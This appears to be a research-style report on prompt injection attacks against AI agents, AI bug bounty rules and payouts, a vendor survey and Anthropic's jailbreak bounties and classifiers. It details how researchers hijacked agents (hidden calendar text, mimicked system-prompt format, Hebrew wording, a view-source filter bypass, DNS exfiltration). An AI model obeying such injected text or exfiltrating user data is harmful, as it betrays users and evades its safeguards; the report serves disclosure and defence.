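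Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that begins with a calendar invitation to what looks like a job interview. The invitation has many blank lines below the normal details, followed by more text where few people would scroll. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent processes the whole invitation. The hidden part includes a fake button and a warning that the real one is broken. The fake button sends the agent to the attacker's website, which presents a search through the computer's folders as a treasure hunt that the agent must finish to accept the meeting. The agent finds a file of passwords, opens it, and visits a web address that includes the file's contents. The attacker then reads them in the server's log.

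Zenity Labs used several methods to evade Perplexity's guardrails against prompt injection. The instructions on the website were in Hebrew and avoided words such as "password". The researchers had also extracted Comet's system prompt, which showed them the format Comet used for internal reminders, and they copied that format in the invitation. The leaked prompt helped them make their text look official, though bounty programmes tend to treat such leaks as minor. In one run, Comet showed a warning only after it had sent the data, and in another, with the agent working in the background, it showed no warning.

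The researchers used one account as the attacker and another as the victim, and rewrote the invitation until it worked with many different user requests. A criminal could do the same in private and then send the real target a single invitation. Zenity Labs considers this rehearsal a good opportunity to catch attackers because it involves so many failed attempts. Zenity Labs published videos of the attack but no success rate, so its claim of reliability is hard to assess.

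In November, Bugcrowd raised the report to P1, its top grade, and Perplexity classified the flaw as critical. Perplexity's first fix, on 23 January 2026, blocked the agent from opening "file://" addresses. Four days later, Zenity Labs reported that the fix could be bypassed by putting the browser's prefix for viewing a page's source code in front of a "file://" address. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed two days later that it worked.

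This repair was more thorough than a better filter for suspicious text would have been, because the block is part of the browser's code and applies regardless of what the model has read. Users can still open their own files. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, but this protection is weaker because it relies more on the model.

Even so, the agent could still mistake an invitation for an order and still had access to the websites where the user was logged in. Zenity describes a second attack on Comet that targeted credentials instead of files. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covered similar attacks by Zenity on two other browser agents, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Zenity used emails and posts on X to take over accounts and make unauthorised purchases on Amazon. It had reported its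 findings in late 2025 and early 2026, and SecurityWeek described the flaws as still unpatched.

### Have criminals used these attacks?

EchoLeak, CurXecute and the attack on Comet were all demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use, but only its discoverers are known to have used it to take data.

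An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, had real victims. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that users filed on GitHub. On 9 February 2026 the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit it, after getting no response from Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that eight days later an unknown attacker used the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline on npm, a public store of software packages. For eight hours, every developer who updated Cline's command-line program also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a prompt injection in the title of a single problem report. The attack also depended on ordinary weaknesses in how the project stored build files and login credentials.

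To find out how common such attempts are, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion public web pages. It looked for phrases typical of injections, had its Gemini model classify the results, and then had people check them. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or efforts to keep AI agents away from a site. Only a few were attempts to steal data, and those were crude. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

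The search could not have found an attack like EchoLeak, because an archive of the public web does not contain private emails, calendar invitations or Slack messages, and Aim Labs had deliberately avoided the phrases that give an injection away. Google's results therefore suggest that attackers were not yet planting sophisticated injections on ordinary websites in large numbers, but they offer little evidence about attacks on particular companies. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

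Companies have also tried prompt injection for ordinary business reasons. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was a measure against abuse and promised to stop.

### The four steps that the attacks share

These thefts happen when the system takes in hostile text, the model treats that text as an instruction, the system has access to valuable data, and there is a way to send that data out. The second condition is the same every time, but the way in, the data, and the way out vary.

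| Attack | How the text gets in | What the system can reach | What leads out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieves | The employee's files and messages | An image request that passes through Teams |
| SearchLeak | A link that the employee clicks | The employee's email and files | An image request that passes through Bing |
| CurXecute | A Slack message | The developer's computer | The command that the attacker chose |
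| PerplexedBrowser | A calendar invitation | Files on the user's computer | A visit to the attacker's website |

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison lists only three elements because he assumes the model will follow instructions in the untrusted content. A company can use his list to check a product before anyone has found a specific flaw. Copilot, for instance, had all three elements because it could read outside emails and internal files and display images from the web.

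The last step is necessary for theft but not for every kind of harm. An attacker using CurXecute could have deleted a developer's files without sending any data out. The attacker who targeted Cline wanted to get software onto other people's computers through Cline's own npm account.

An attack fails if any one of its steps fails, so a vendor can stop it without solving prompt injection. The known repairs by Microsoft, Cursor and Perplexity mostly limited what the system could reach or how data could leave, and ordinary code can enforce such limits. But an attacker can usually carry out each step in more than one way. Within four days, Zenity Labs found another way to reach the same files.

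The ways data can leave a system are particularly easy to overlook, because many of them do not look like communication. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports on SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer records held by Agentforce, the AI agents of the business software company Salesforce. The data left through the domain name system, which computers use to look up a website's numerical address. An attacker who controls a domain can receive the lookups for it, so stolen data can travel inside the name being looked up, before the computer opens any web page.

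## What do bounty programmes accept, and what do they pay?

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules on which flaws in their AI services earn a reward. OpenAI runs separate programmes for security and safety, each with its own rules. The reward for the same attack can vary widely between programmes, and even a way to steal data from an assistant may earn nothing.

| Programme | What it accepts | What it excludes | Rewards |
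|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI programme (October 2025) | Eight kinds of flaw in which a generative model plays an essential part | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, and prompt injection as such | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot (rules of April 2026) | 14 kinds of flaw in the consumer chatbot, of at least Moderate severity | Harmful or false output, leaked system prompts, injections that affect only the attacker, denial of service | $250 to $30,000, but at most $8,000 for the two kinds that require an AI model |
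| OpenAI, security (rewards of November 2026) | Conventional security flaws in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, the API and other products | The content of prompts and responses, unless it has a verifiable security impact | Up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product, $100,000 for an exceptional one, $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI, safety (March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, and bypasses of content rules that cause no demonstrable harm | Up to $7,500 |
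| Anthropic, public programme on HackerOne (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, denial of service, social engineering | The policy text gives no scale, only two special awards of $100 |

The exclusions for OpenAI's security bounty come from OpenAI's 2024 rules, which are older than the rewards beside them.

### What the programmes accept

Google used to handle AI reports under its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two Google employees as admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn’t always clear". Google's new AI bounty programme accepts a report if interaction with a generative model is integral to the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, so a report of an unprotected storage folder containing Gemini users' chats would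 presumably go to one of Google's other programmes.

Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists what an attack must do to qualify:

- change a victim's account or data
- leak sensitive information without the user's approval
- enable convincing phishing, by planting web code that stays on a Google-branded site and reaches other users
- steal a model's parameters
- manipulate a victim's AI environment in a lasting way
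- extract other data
- use server features without authorisation
- cause a lasting denial of service

Two of these entries fill gaps in Google's 2023 table. Theft now has its own entry, and the entry for lasting manipulation of the AI environment seems to cover planted memories.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers problems that could cause real harm but do not count as security vulnerabilities. OpenAI will pay if an attacker's text reliably hijacks someone else's agent, or if an agent does something harmful without any attacker, such as performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale. The programme also accepts reports of model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, and of ways to evade bans or controls against automated use. Reports of access to features or data beyond a user's permissions go to the security bounty instead. OpenAI's staff can move reports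 between the two programmes.

Microsoft's bounty coverage depends on the type of account. Its Copilot bounty covers the consumer chatbot, including the WhatsApp and Telegram versions, and researchers must test it with a personal account. The programme does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work, which EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected. Microsoft offered awards for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, but only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. At other times, researchers may still receive an award under the Standard Award Policy, a fallback for reports that fit no specific programme.

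Anthropic's public programme covers infrastructure and code, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking. Other software on the computer may then run an edited file, so an attacker who influences the edit might get code to run. Under the policy Anthropic published on 7 May 2026, this is not a vulnerability, because the user chose the mode and is responsible for the result. CurXecute differed because Cursor wrote its settings file before the developer could accept or reject the change.

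### What they leave out

None of the five programmes pays for a jailbreak that merely produces forbidden content, though OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for some jailbreaks through separate programmes. The vendors take ordinary reports of bad output through other channels. Anthropic provides an email address, and Microsoft has a category called "AI derived harm" in its reporting portal. Google directs people to the feedback function inside each product because it wants reports to include the model, the context and other technical details.

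Press reports conflict on whether Google accepts prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine lists it as out of scope, while TechRadar includes it among the flaws that Google wants. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's own examples. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. The other summarises all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Google therefore appears to pay for what an attacker achieves through prompt injection rather than for the injection alone, which may explain the conflicting reports. Microsoft grades severity in a similar way.

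Some exclusions depend on what the vendor already knows. Microsoft's rules exclude "vulnerability patterns or categories" for which it is investigating broad mitigations. Taken literally, this could rule out almost any prompt injection, since every large vendor is looking for a general defence. Microsoft presumably applies the rule more narrowly, because it still offers an award for inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection. Anthropic was more specific in May 2026, when it was working on a general fix for attacks that get past Claude Code's request for permission to run a command. It warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of such attacks as duplicates.

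A researcher may spend weeks on an attack and then learn that the vendor already had the whole class of problem on an internal list, which an outsider cannot check. The vendor's position is also reasonable, because one repair may fix 50 variations on the same weakness. Anthropic pays one bounty for vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause, and pays only the first person to report a flaw.

Microsoft also tells outside researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. But they may find it hard to tell whether a bad result came from the model or from Microsoft's software around it.

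### How vendors set the amount

Google's rewards depend on the kind of flaw and the importance of the product. Its flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps, and the main Workspace programs such as Gmail and Drive. SecurityWeek reports that reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in this tier and up to $15,000 in the standard tier. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier and up to $10,000 in the third, called "other". Bonuses for the quality and novelty of a report can raise the top reward to $30,000.

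Google pays at most $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. This is surprisingly little, given that Microsoft grades the theft of a confidential model as Critical. The most likely explanation is that someone who steals a model's weights by breaking into a server would report the break-in to another Google programme. The AI programme would then cover only theft through the model's answers, which usually recovers just part of a model.

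Microsoft bases its payments on the kind of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. It pays $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical code injection flaw and $10,000 for a low-quality one. Critical access control flaws can earn $20,000, and information disclosure flaws $12,000. The two AI-specific kinds of flaw are in the lowest-paid group, along with cross-site scripting, where the best report on a critical flaw earns $8,000.

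OpenAI raised its maximum security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). Its November 2026 increase was aimed at flaws below the exceptional level. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the award ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base award for an exceptional flaw stayed at $100,000, but a multiplier for good reports and a five-level loyalty scheme can raise the total to $172,000. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports awaiting payment and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days.

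OpenAI's announcement of the safety bounty gave no amounts. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum of $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem with clear recommendations for dealing with it. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives the same figure and also mentions $100,000, which was the maximum for the security bounty at the time. OpenAI reserves the right to decide the amount, so a safety award could be larger.

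Anthropic distinguishes core from non-core products and treats anything in preview or beta as non-core for its first month. It may pay $100 for a report that only leads to a documentation change, or for a flaw that another company fixes.

Researchers must also follow a programme's rules to get paid. Microsoft asks testers to put "MSOBB" in their account names, and Anthropic requires a HackerOne email address and a label on every web request, so that both can tell researchers from attackers. Anthropic also excludes residents of countries under US sanctions and asks researchers to wait for written confirmation before publishing anything. Google, whose policy Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence", requires reasonable notice before publication but does not try to control what researchers disclose.

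### What one stolen email would earn

Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send messages. An attacker shares a document containing hidden text with the user. When the user later asks the assistant an ordinary question, the assistant reads the document, and the hidden text makes it send one of the user's emails to the attacker without the user clicking anything. A researcher demonstrates this with two accounts of their own, the attack works nearly every time, and the report is excellent.

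| Vendor | Probable classification | Highest base reward | What could change the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Theft of sensitive data from a flagship product | $15,000 | Bonuses, or $20,000 if sending the email counts as changing the account |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Critical inference manipulation | $8,000 | $12,000 if Microsoft accepts it as information disclosure |
| OpenAI | Third-party prompt injection, under the safety bounty | $7,500 | Up to $30,000 if OpenAI accepts it as a critical security flaw |
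| Anthropic | Unclear | Not stated | Whether the researcher can identify a fault in the code |

Google's row is the most certain because the attack closely resembles one of Google's own examples. The researcher could argue that the higher amount applies because the assistant acted from the victim's account and left a message in the sent folder. A single panel now reviews all reports and pays the highest reward available under either the security or the abuse rules, so the researcher doesn't have to pick the right category. If bonuses raised $15,000 by the same proportion as they can raise $20,000, the total would be $22,500.

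Microsoft also pays only the highest award for which a report qualifies. But its severity table lists prompt injection under inference manipulation, so $8,000 is the safer estimate. A careless report of the same attack would earn $2,000. In the 2026 hacking event, a participant could have earned at most $8,000 for the attack in Microsoft 365 Copilot under either heading.

OpenAI's safety bounty rules describe this attack in almost the same words and require it to work at least half the time. The company's security bounty could pay four times as much, but the researcher would have to show that ordinary software had failed, for example by letting the assistant use a mailbox the user had never connected.

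Anthropic's policy excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It does not mention prompt injection. If an injected prompt makes an assistant email a stranger, the assistant has done more than produce bad content, so a researcher can argue that the exclusion does not apply. The argument would be stronger if the attack also bypassed a check that required the user's approval before sending.

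The victim loses the same email every time, so the differences come from how each vendor classifies the attack. This gives researchers a reason to look for an ordinary software flaw in the attack chain, such as EchoLeak's bypass of the external-link filter. Vendors also benefit because they can repair that flaw.

### Microsoft's falling price for inference manipulation

A report of the same theft could have earned far more from Microsoft in late 2024, after the company raised its awards on 19 November. Microsoft then offered up to $30,000 for critical inference manipulation. Each range below runs from the award for a low-quality report to the award for a high-quality one.

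| Severity of the inference manipulation | Late 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $12,000 to $30,000 | $2,000 to $8,000 |
| Important | $4,000 to $12,000 | $1,250 to $4,000 |
| Moderate | Nothing | $250 to $1,000 |

In 2026 the programme paid less for the highest-quality report on a critical flaw than it had paid in 2024 for the lowest-quality report it would accept on one. Its advertised maximum stayed at $30,000, so the change was easy to miss.

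Microsoft's revision history does not mention the cut. It could have happened on 21 January 2025, when the company added new kinds of flaw to the awards, or on 16 May, when it "updated" the table. The January change suggests a possible motive. Until then, the programme had paid the same for all three of its AI-specific kinds of flaw. When Microsoft added ordinary flaws, it had to decide what a hijacked model was worth compared with a hijacked server, and it now pays $30,000 for some attacks that run code on its systems. Or prompt injections may have become too easy to find to be worth $30,000 each.

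Severity no longer determines the size of a bounty. Microsoft grades a prompt injection that steals data without the user clicking anything as Critical, the same grade as a serious code injection, but pays about a quarter as much for the prompt injection.

### What researchers have earned

Typical rewards are much smaller than the maximums. A few days after OpenAI's safety bounty opened, Quinn found that it had paid an average of $500 for two reports. By then, the security bounty had rewarded 417 flaws since 2023. Its average reward over the previous three months was $590.95, when the maximum was $100,000. The November increase should have raised that average.

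Google had paid over $430,000 for AI reports by October 2025, two years after it began to accept them. Brown and Jaycox put the first year's total at a little over $50,000, so most of the money came in the second year. Across all its bounties, Google paid $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024 and $17.1 million to 747 in 2025, according to heise online's *Google*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* calls the 2025 total a record. The AI rewards amount to about 1.5% of those two years' payouts, although the periods do not match exactly.

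TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives newer figures of $350,000 for the AI programme and $890,000 for all AI payouts. Even if Google paid the full $890,000 in 2025, that would be only about 5% of its bounty payments that year.

The small share does not show that Google's AI services are unusually secure. The AI programme counts only flaws in which the model plays an essential part, and many of the most serious ones in an AI service are ordinary security flaws. Google also had far more products without generative AI for researchers to test. Google paid researchers an average of about $22,900 each in 2025, but this does not show what an individual can expect, because a few large awards can raise the average considerably and hacking events accounted for about a fifth of the payouts.

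### The Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors

Google and Microsoft have run bounties for years, but most companies that sell AI products are much smaller. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh surveyed 264 companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, including model providers, makers of AI applications and data science platforms. To find out whether each company had a reporting policy, they searched bounty platforms, the web and a database of security.txt files, which websites use to tell people where to report flaws.

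The researchers found some kind of policy or contact at 168 companies and sorted the contents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. The policies of 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two of them independently labelled 100 passages. Their labels were fairly consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect agreement.

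Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Another 40% offered rewards, 16% had a disclosure programme without rewards, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI risks, though 48% of model providers did. Data science platforms were the most likely to have no channel (68%), perhaps because outsiders have less access to their products.

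Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% also offered safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest. Companies with experienced security teams are likely both to mention AI and to offer safe harbour, so the difference probably doesn't mean that thinking about AI made companies more generous to researchers.

Piao and colleagues found only 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the nine offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary flaw.

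The kinds of flaw that vendors accepted varied widely. These are the numbers of policies that explicitly included or excluded some of them:

| Kind of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accepted flaws defined by the security rule they broke, but were more divided over flaws defined by a technique or by bad content. The most common reasons for exclusion were that a report demonstrated no impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five vendors objected that such problems could not be reproduced. Only two, one of them OpenAI, argued that nobody could patch them, although that argument is prominent in public discussion of AI bounties.

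Piao and colleagues describe two ways to interpret these differences. On one view, AI flaws need no special rules, so a vendor should pay for a flaw that leaks a customer's data whether the attacker used SQL or a prompt. On the other view, AI flaws need separate rules and perhaps separate staff, because a data scientist may have to retrain a model where a programmer would correct a line of code. The first view works well for theft but is little help with reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, since that breaks no security rule.

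Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents in a public database that Piao and colleagues linked to the vendors, yet only 5% of vendors accepted such reports. The real gap may be smaller, because the database relies heavily on press coverage, which is more likely to include visible failures than quiet thefts. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least collect these reports and track the trends, but do not conclude that vendors should pay for them.

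The study covers only what companies publish, and a company may fix AI flaws without mentioning them in its policy. The researchers cite Cursor, which did this when it fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. They could not see the rules of ten private programmes, and may have missed some contact addresses. Gartner's lists favour established products, so smaller vendors that build on other companies' models may well offer security researchers less. The counts in the table are also small, so a few new policies could change the findings.

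At least one date in the study looks doubtful. Piao and colleagues write that the software company Asana accepted prompt injection in 2020, giving March in one passage and June in another, but the term did not exist until 2022. If this is an error, it affects their account of how quickly vendors reacted to new attacks, but not the counts of current policies.

### Changes since August 2025

The study's data end in August 2025, and several of the largest vendors have changed their rules since. Google opened a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025 and listed its rewards for security and abuse reports in one table. OpenAI kept the two categories apart and opened a second bounty in March 2026. Piao and colleagues had counted OpenAI among eight "back channel" vendors, which accepted reports about AI problems through a separate route without paying for them. OpenAI now pays for reports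 of hijacked agents, but jailbreaks remain outside both of its public programmes.

GitHub, another of the eight, split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). If other companies do the same, outsiders will find it harder to repeat the Edinburgh survey, because they usually cannot see a private programme's scope and prices.

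In contrast to the new programmes, Microsoft narrowed its Copilot bounty in September 2025 by dropping model manipulation, and the bounty now names fewer AI-specific flaws than it did in 2023.

All of these companies already had a reporting channel in 2025, so their new rules don't affect anyone who finds a flaw in a product from one of the 96 vendors that had no channel.

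## Is a jailbreak a bug?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties, and more of the policies in the Edinburgh study excluded jailbreaks than accepted them. But Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for one kind of jailbreak, and OpenAI offers $50,000 in a private programme. None of these companies pays for jailbreaks in general, so they disagree only about whether some jailbreaks are dangerous enough, and well enough defined, to treat like security flaws.

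### The case against

Most jailbreaks fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. The service keeps running, nobody else's data leaks, and the forbidden text appears only in the user's own session. The text is also often harmless. OpenAI says it will not pay for results such as rude language or information that anyone can find with a search engine.

Jailbreaks are also hard to fix, since no single line of code makes a model answer a forbidden question. Google says such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a position that Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote and dispute in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Even Anthropic, which pays for jailbreaks, concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust against them. A company that paid for every jailbreak might therefore keep paying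 for new wordings that exploit the same weakness, while its triage staff argued over whether each answer was harmful.

### The case for

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session leaves out harm to people who have never used the service, such as the victims of a weapon that a model helped someone build. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with explosives and planning attacks. Bounty rules designed to protect a company's customers don't cover this kind of harm.

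The argument about repair is weaker than it looks, because software never runs out of bugs either, and companies still pay for bug reports one at a time. They also pay for reports of some prompt injections, although nobody can fix the underlying weakness. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

An incident in June 2026 supports them. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it because it had learned that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026,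 *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had repaired a specific jailbreak in under three weeks. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a kind of side effect that software patches usually don't have.

People who find a serious jailbreak also have to decide what to do with it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. A researcher in this position can keep quiet, post the method online or look for a buyer. Some outside organisations pay for jailbreaks. The bounty programme 0DIN rewards them according to severity and impact, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports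 $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

The objection about the user's session seems right for most jailbreaks, but not for a few very dangerous ones. A company that accepts this still needs a way to identify the dangerous ones.

### What "universal" and "detailed" add

"Find a way to make the model misbehave" is too vague a task for a contest, because almost anything could count. Anthropic narrowed it by asking what a person without scientific training would need from a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) lists three conditions: the answers must be reliable, since a novice cannot check them; the model must help with the vast majority of the steps; and the answers must be specific enough to act on. A universal jailbreak meets these conditions because it works on nearly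 all questions in a subject and draws out detailed answers.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a process that has $N$ steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is

$$0.6^N$$

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. Real steps vary in difficulty, and an attacker may already know some of them, so the number is only illustrative. It does explain why Anthropic worries much more about one method that works ten times than about ten methods that each work once.

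The company can also measure both qualities, so that researchers know what to aim for and payment can depend on the results. For "universal", it writes a fixed list of questions and counts how many the model answers when the jailbreak is used. For "detailed", it first puts the questions to a model without safeguards. Another model turns those answers into a rubric, a list of the key facts that a useful answer would contain, and a grader checks how many of them appear in the jailbroken answer. In Anthropic's first bounty, an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the unguarded model.

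Deciding whether a jailbreak is universal still takes some judgement. In a later contest, one person's method needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last question the person had to feed in parts of the answer. Anthropic called the method "borderline-universal".

### The first bounty, with ten questions

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, offering up to $15,000. The bounty tested a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and can stop an answer partway through. They are named after the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content from which Anthropic generates training examples. One rule might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

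Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic described the system's design to them, and for most of the programme it told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic usually describes it as over 3,000 hours.

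None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, though nine contained more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

One report appeared at first to have won, but the cause was an ordinary software flaw. The service sent up to 128 more tokens of text after the classifier had flagged the answer.

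The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. The grading was also imperfect. Many of the best-scoring reports collected points with very long answers full of general information, and Sharma and colleagues believe the scores greatly overstate how useful these answers were to an attacker. They conclude that participants had attacked the grader, the weakest part of the system.

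### The automated test and the public challenge

Anthropic then built a more practical version. Instead of using human attackers to test it, the company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the new classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant.

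Sharma and colleagues measured the 86% after removing prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, so it does not mean that most jailbreaks work on an unprotected Claude. When they instead replayed a sample of prompts from the human bounty, about 14% worked on Claude with only its usual safety training, and adding the bounty's classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Such percentages depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose, and an automated test cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

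Anthropic opened a challenge to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that was borderline universal. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, but it decided to reward all four. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the total reward as $55,000.

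Anthropic's later summary attributes this universal jailbreak to "a bug bounty program", which could be mistaken for the first bounty, but only the public challenge had a winner.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and trained the classifiers on new attacks.

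### Results for the later classifiers

Anthropic held another invitation-only round in May 2025, with rewards of up to $25,000, and then made the bounty permanent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four generations of the defence using similar bounties with eight questions. It classes a jailbreak as high-risk if it draws answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

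| Defence | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The version for commercial use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

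The commercial version first checks Claude's internal activations, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, so it avoids the main fault of the 2024 prototype. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it without finding a universal jailbreak.

There is only weak evidence that the final version resists attacks better than the version before it. If the two were equally strong, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and testers would have found one or none about half the time. The questions, the rewards and the Claude model behind the classifiers also changed between rounds. The final version's clearer advantage is that it needs only 3.5% as much extra computation as the separate input and output classifiers.

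### What a bounty without a winner leaves open

These bounties measure how much work a particular group of people needs to break a particular system, for a certain reward and with a certain amount of feedback. A bounty without a winner puts a limit on how easy the task can be. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

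$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

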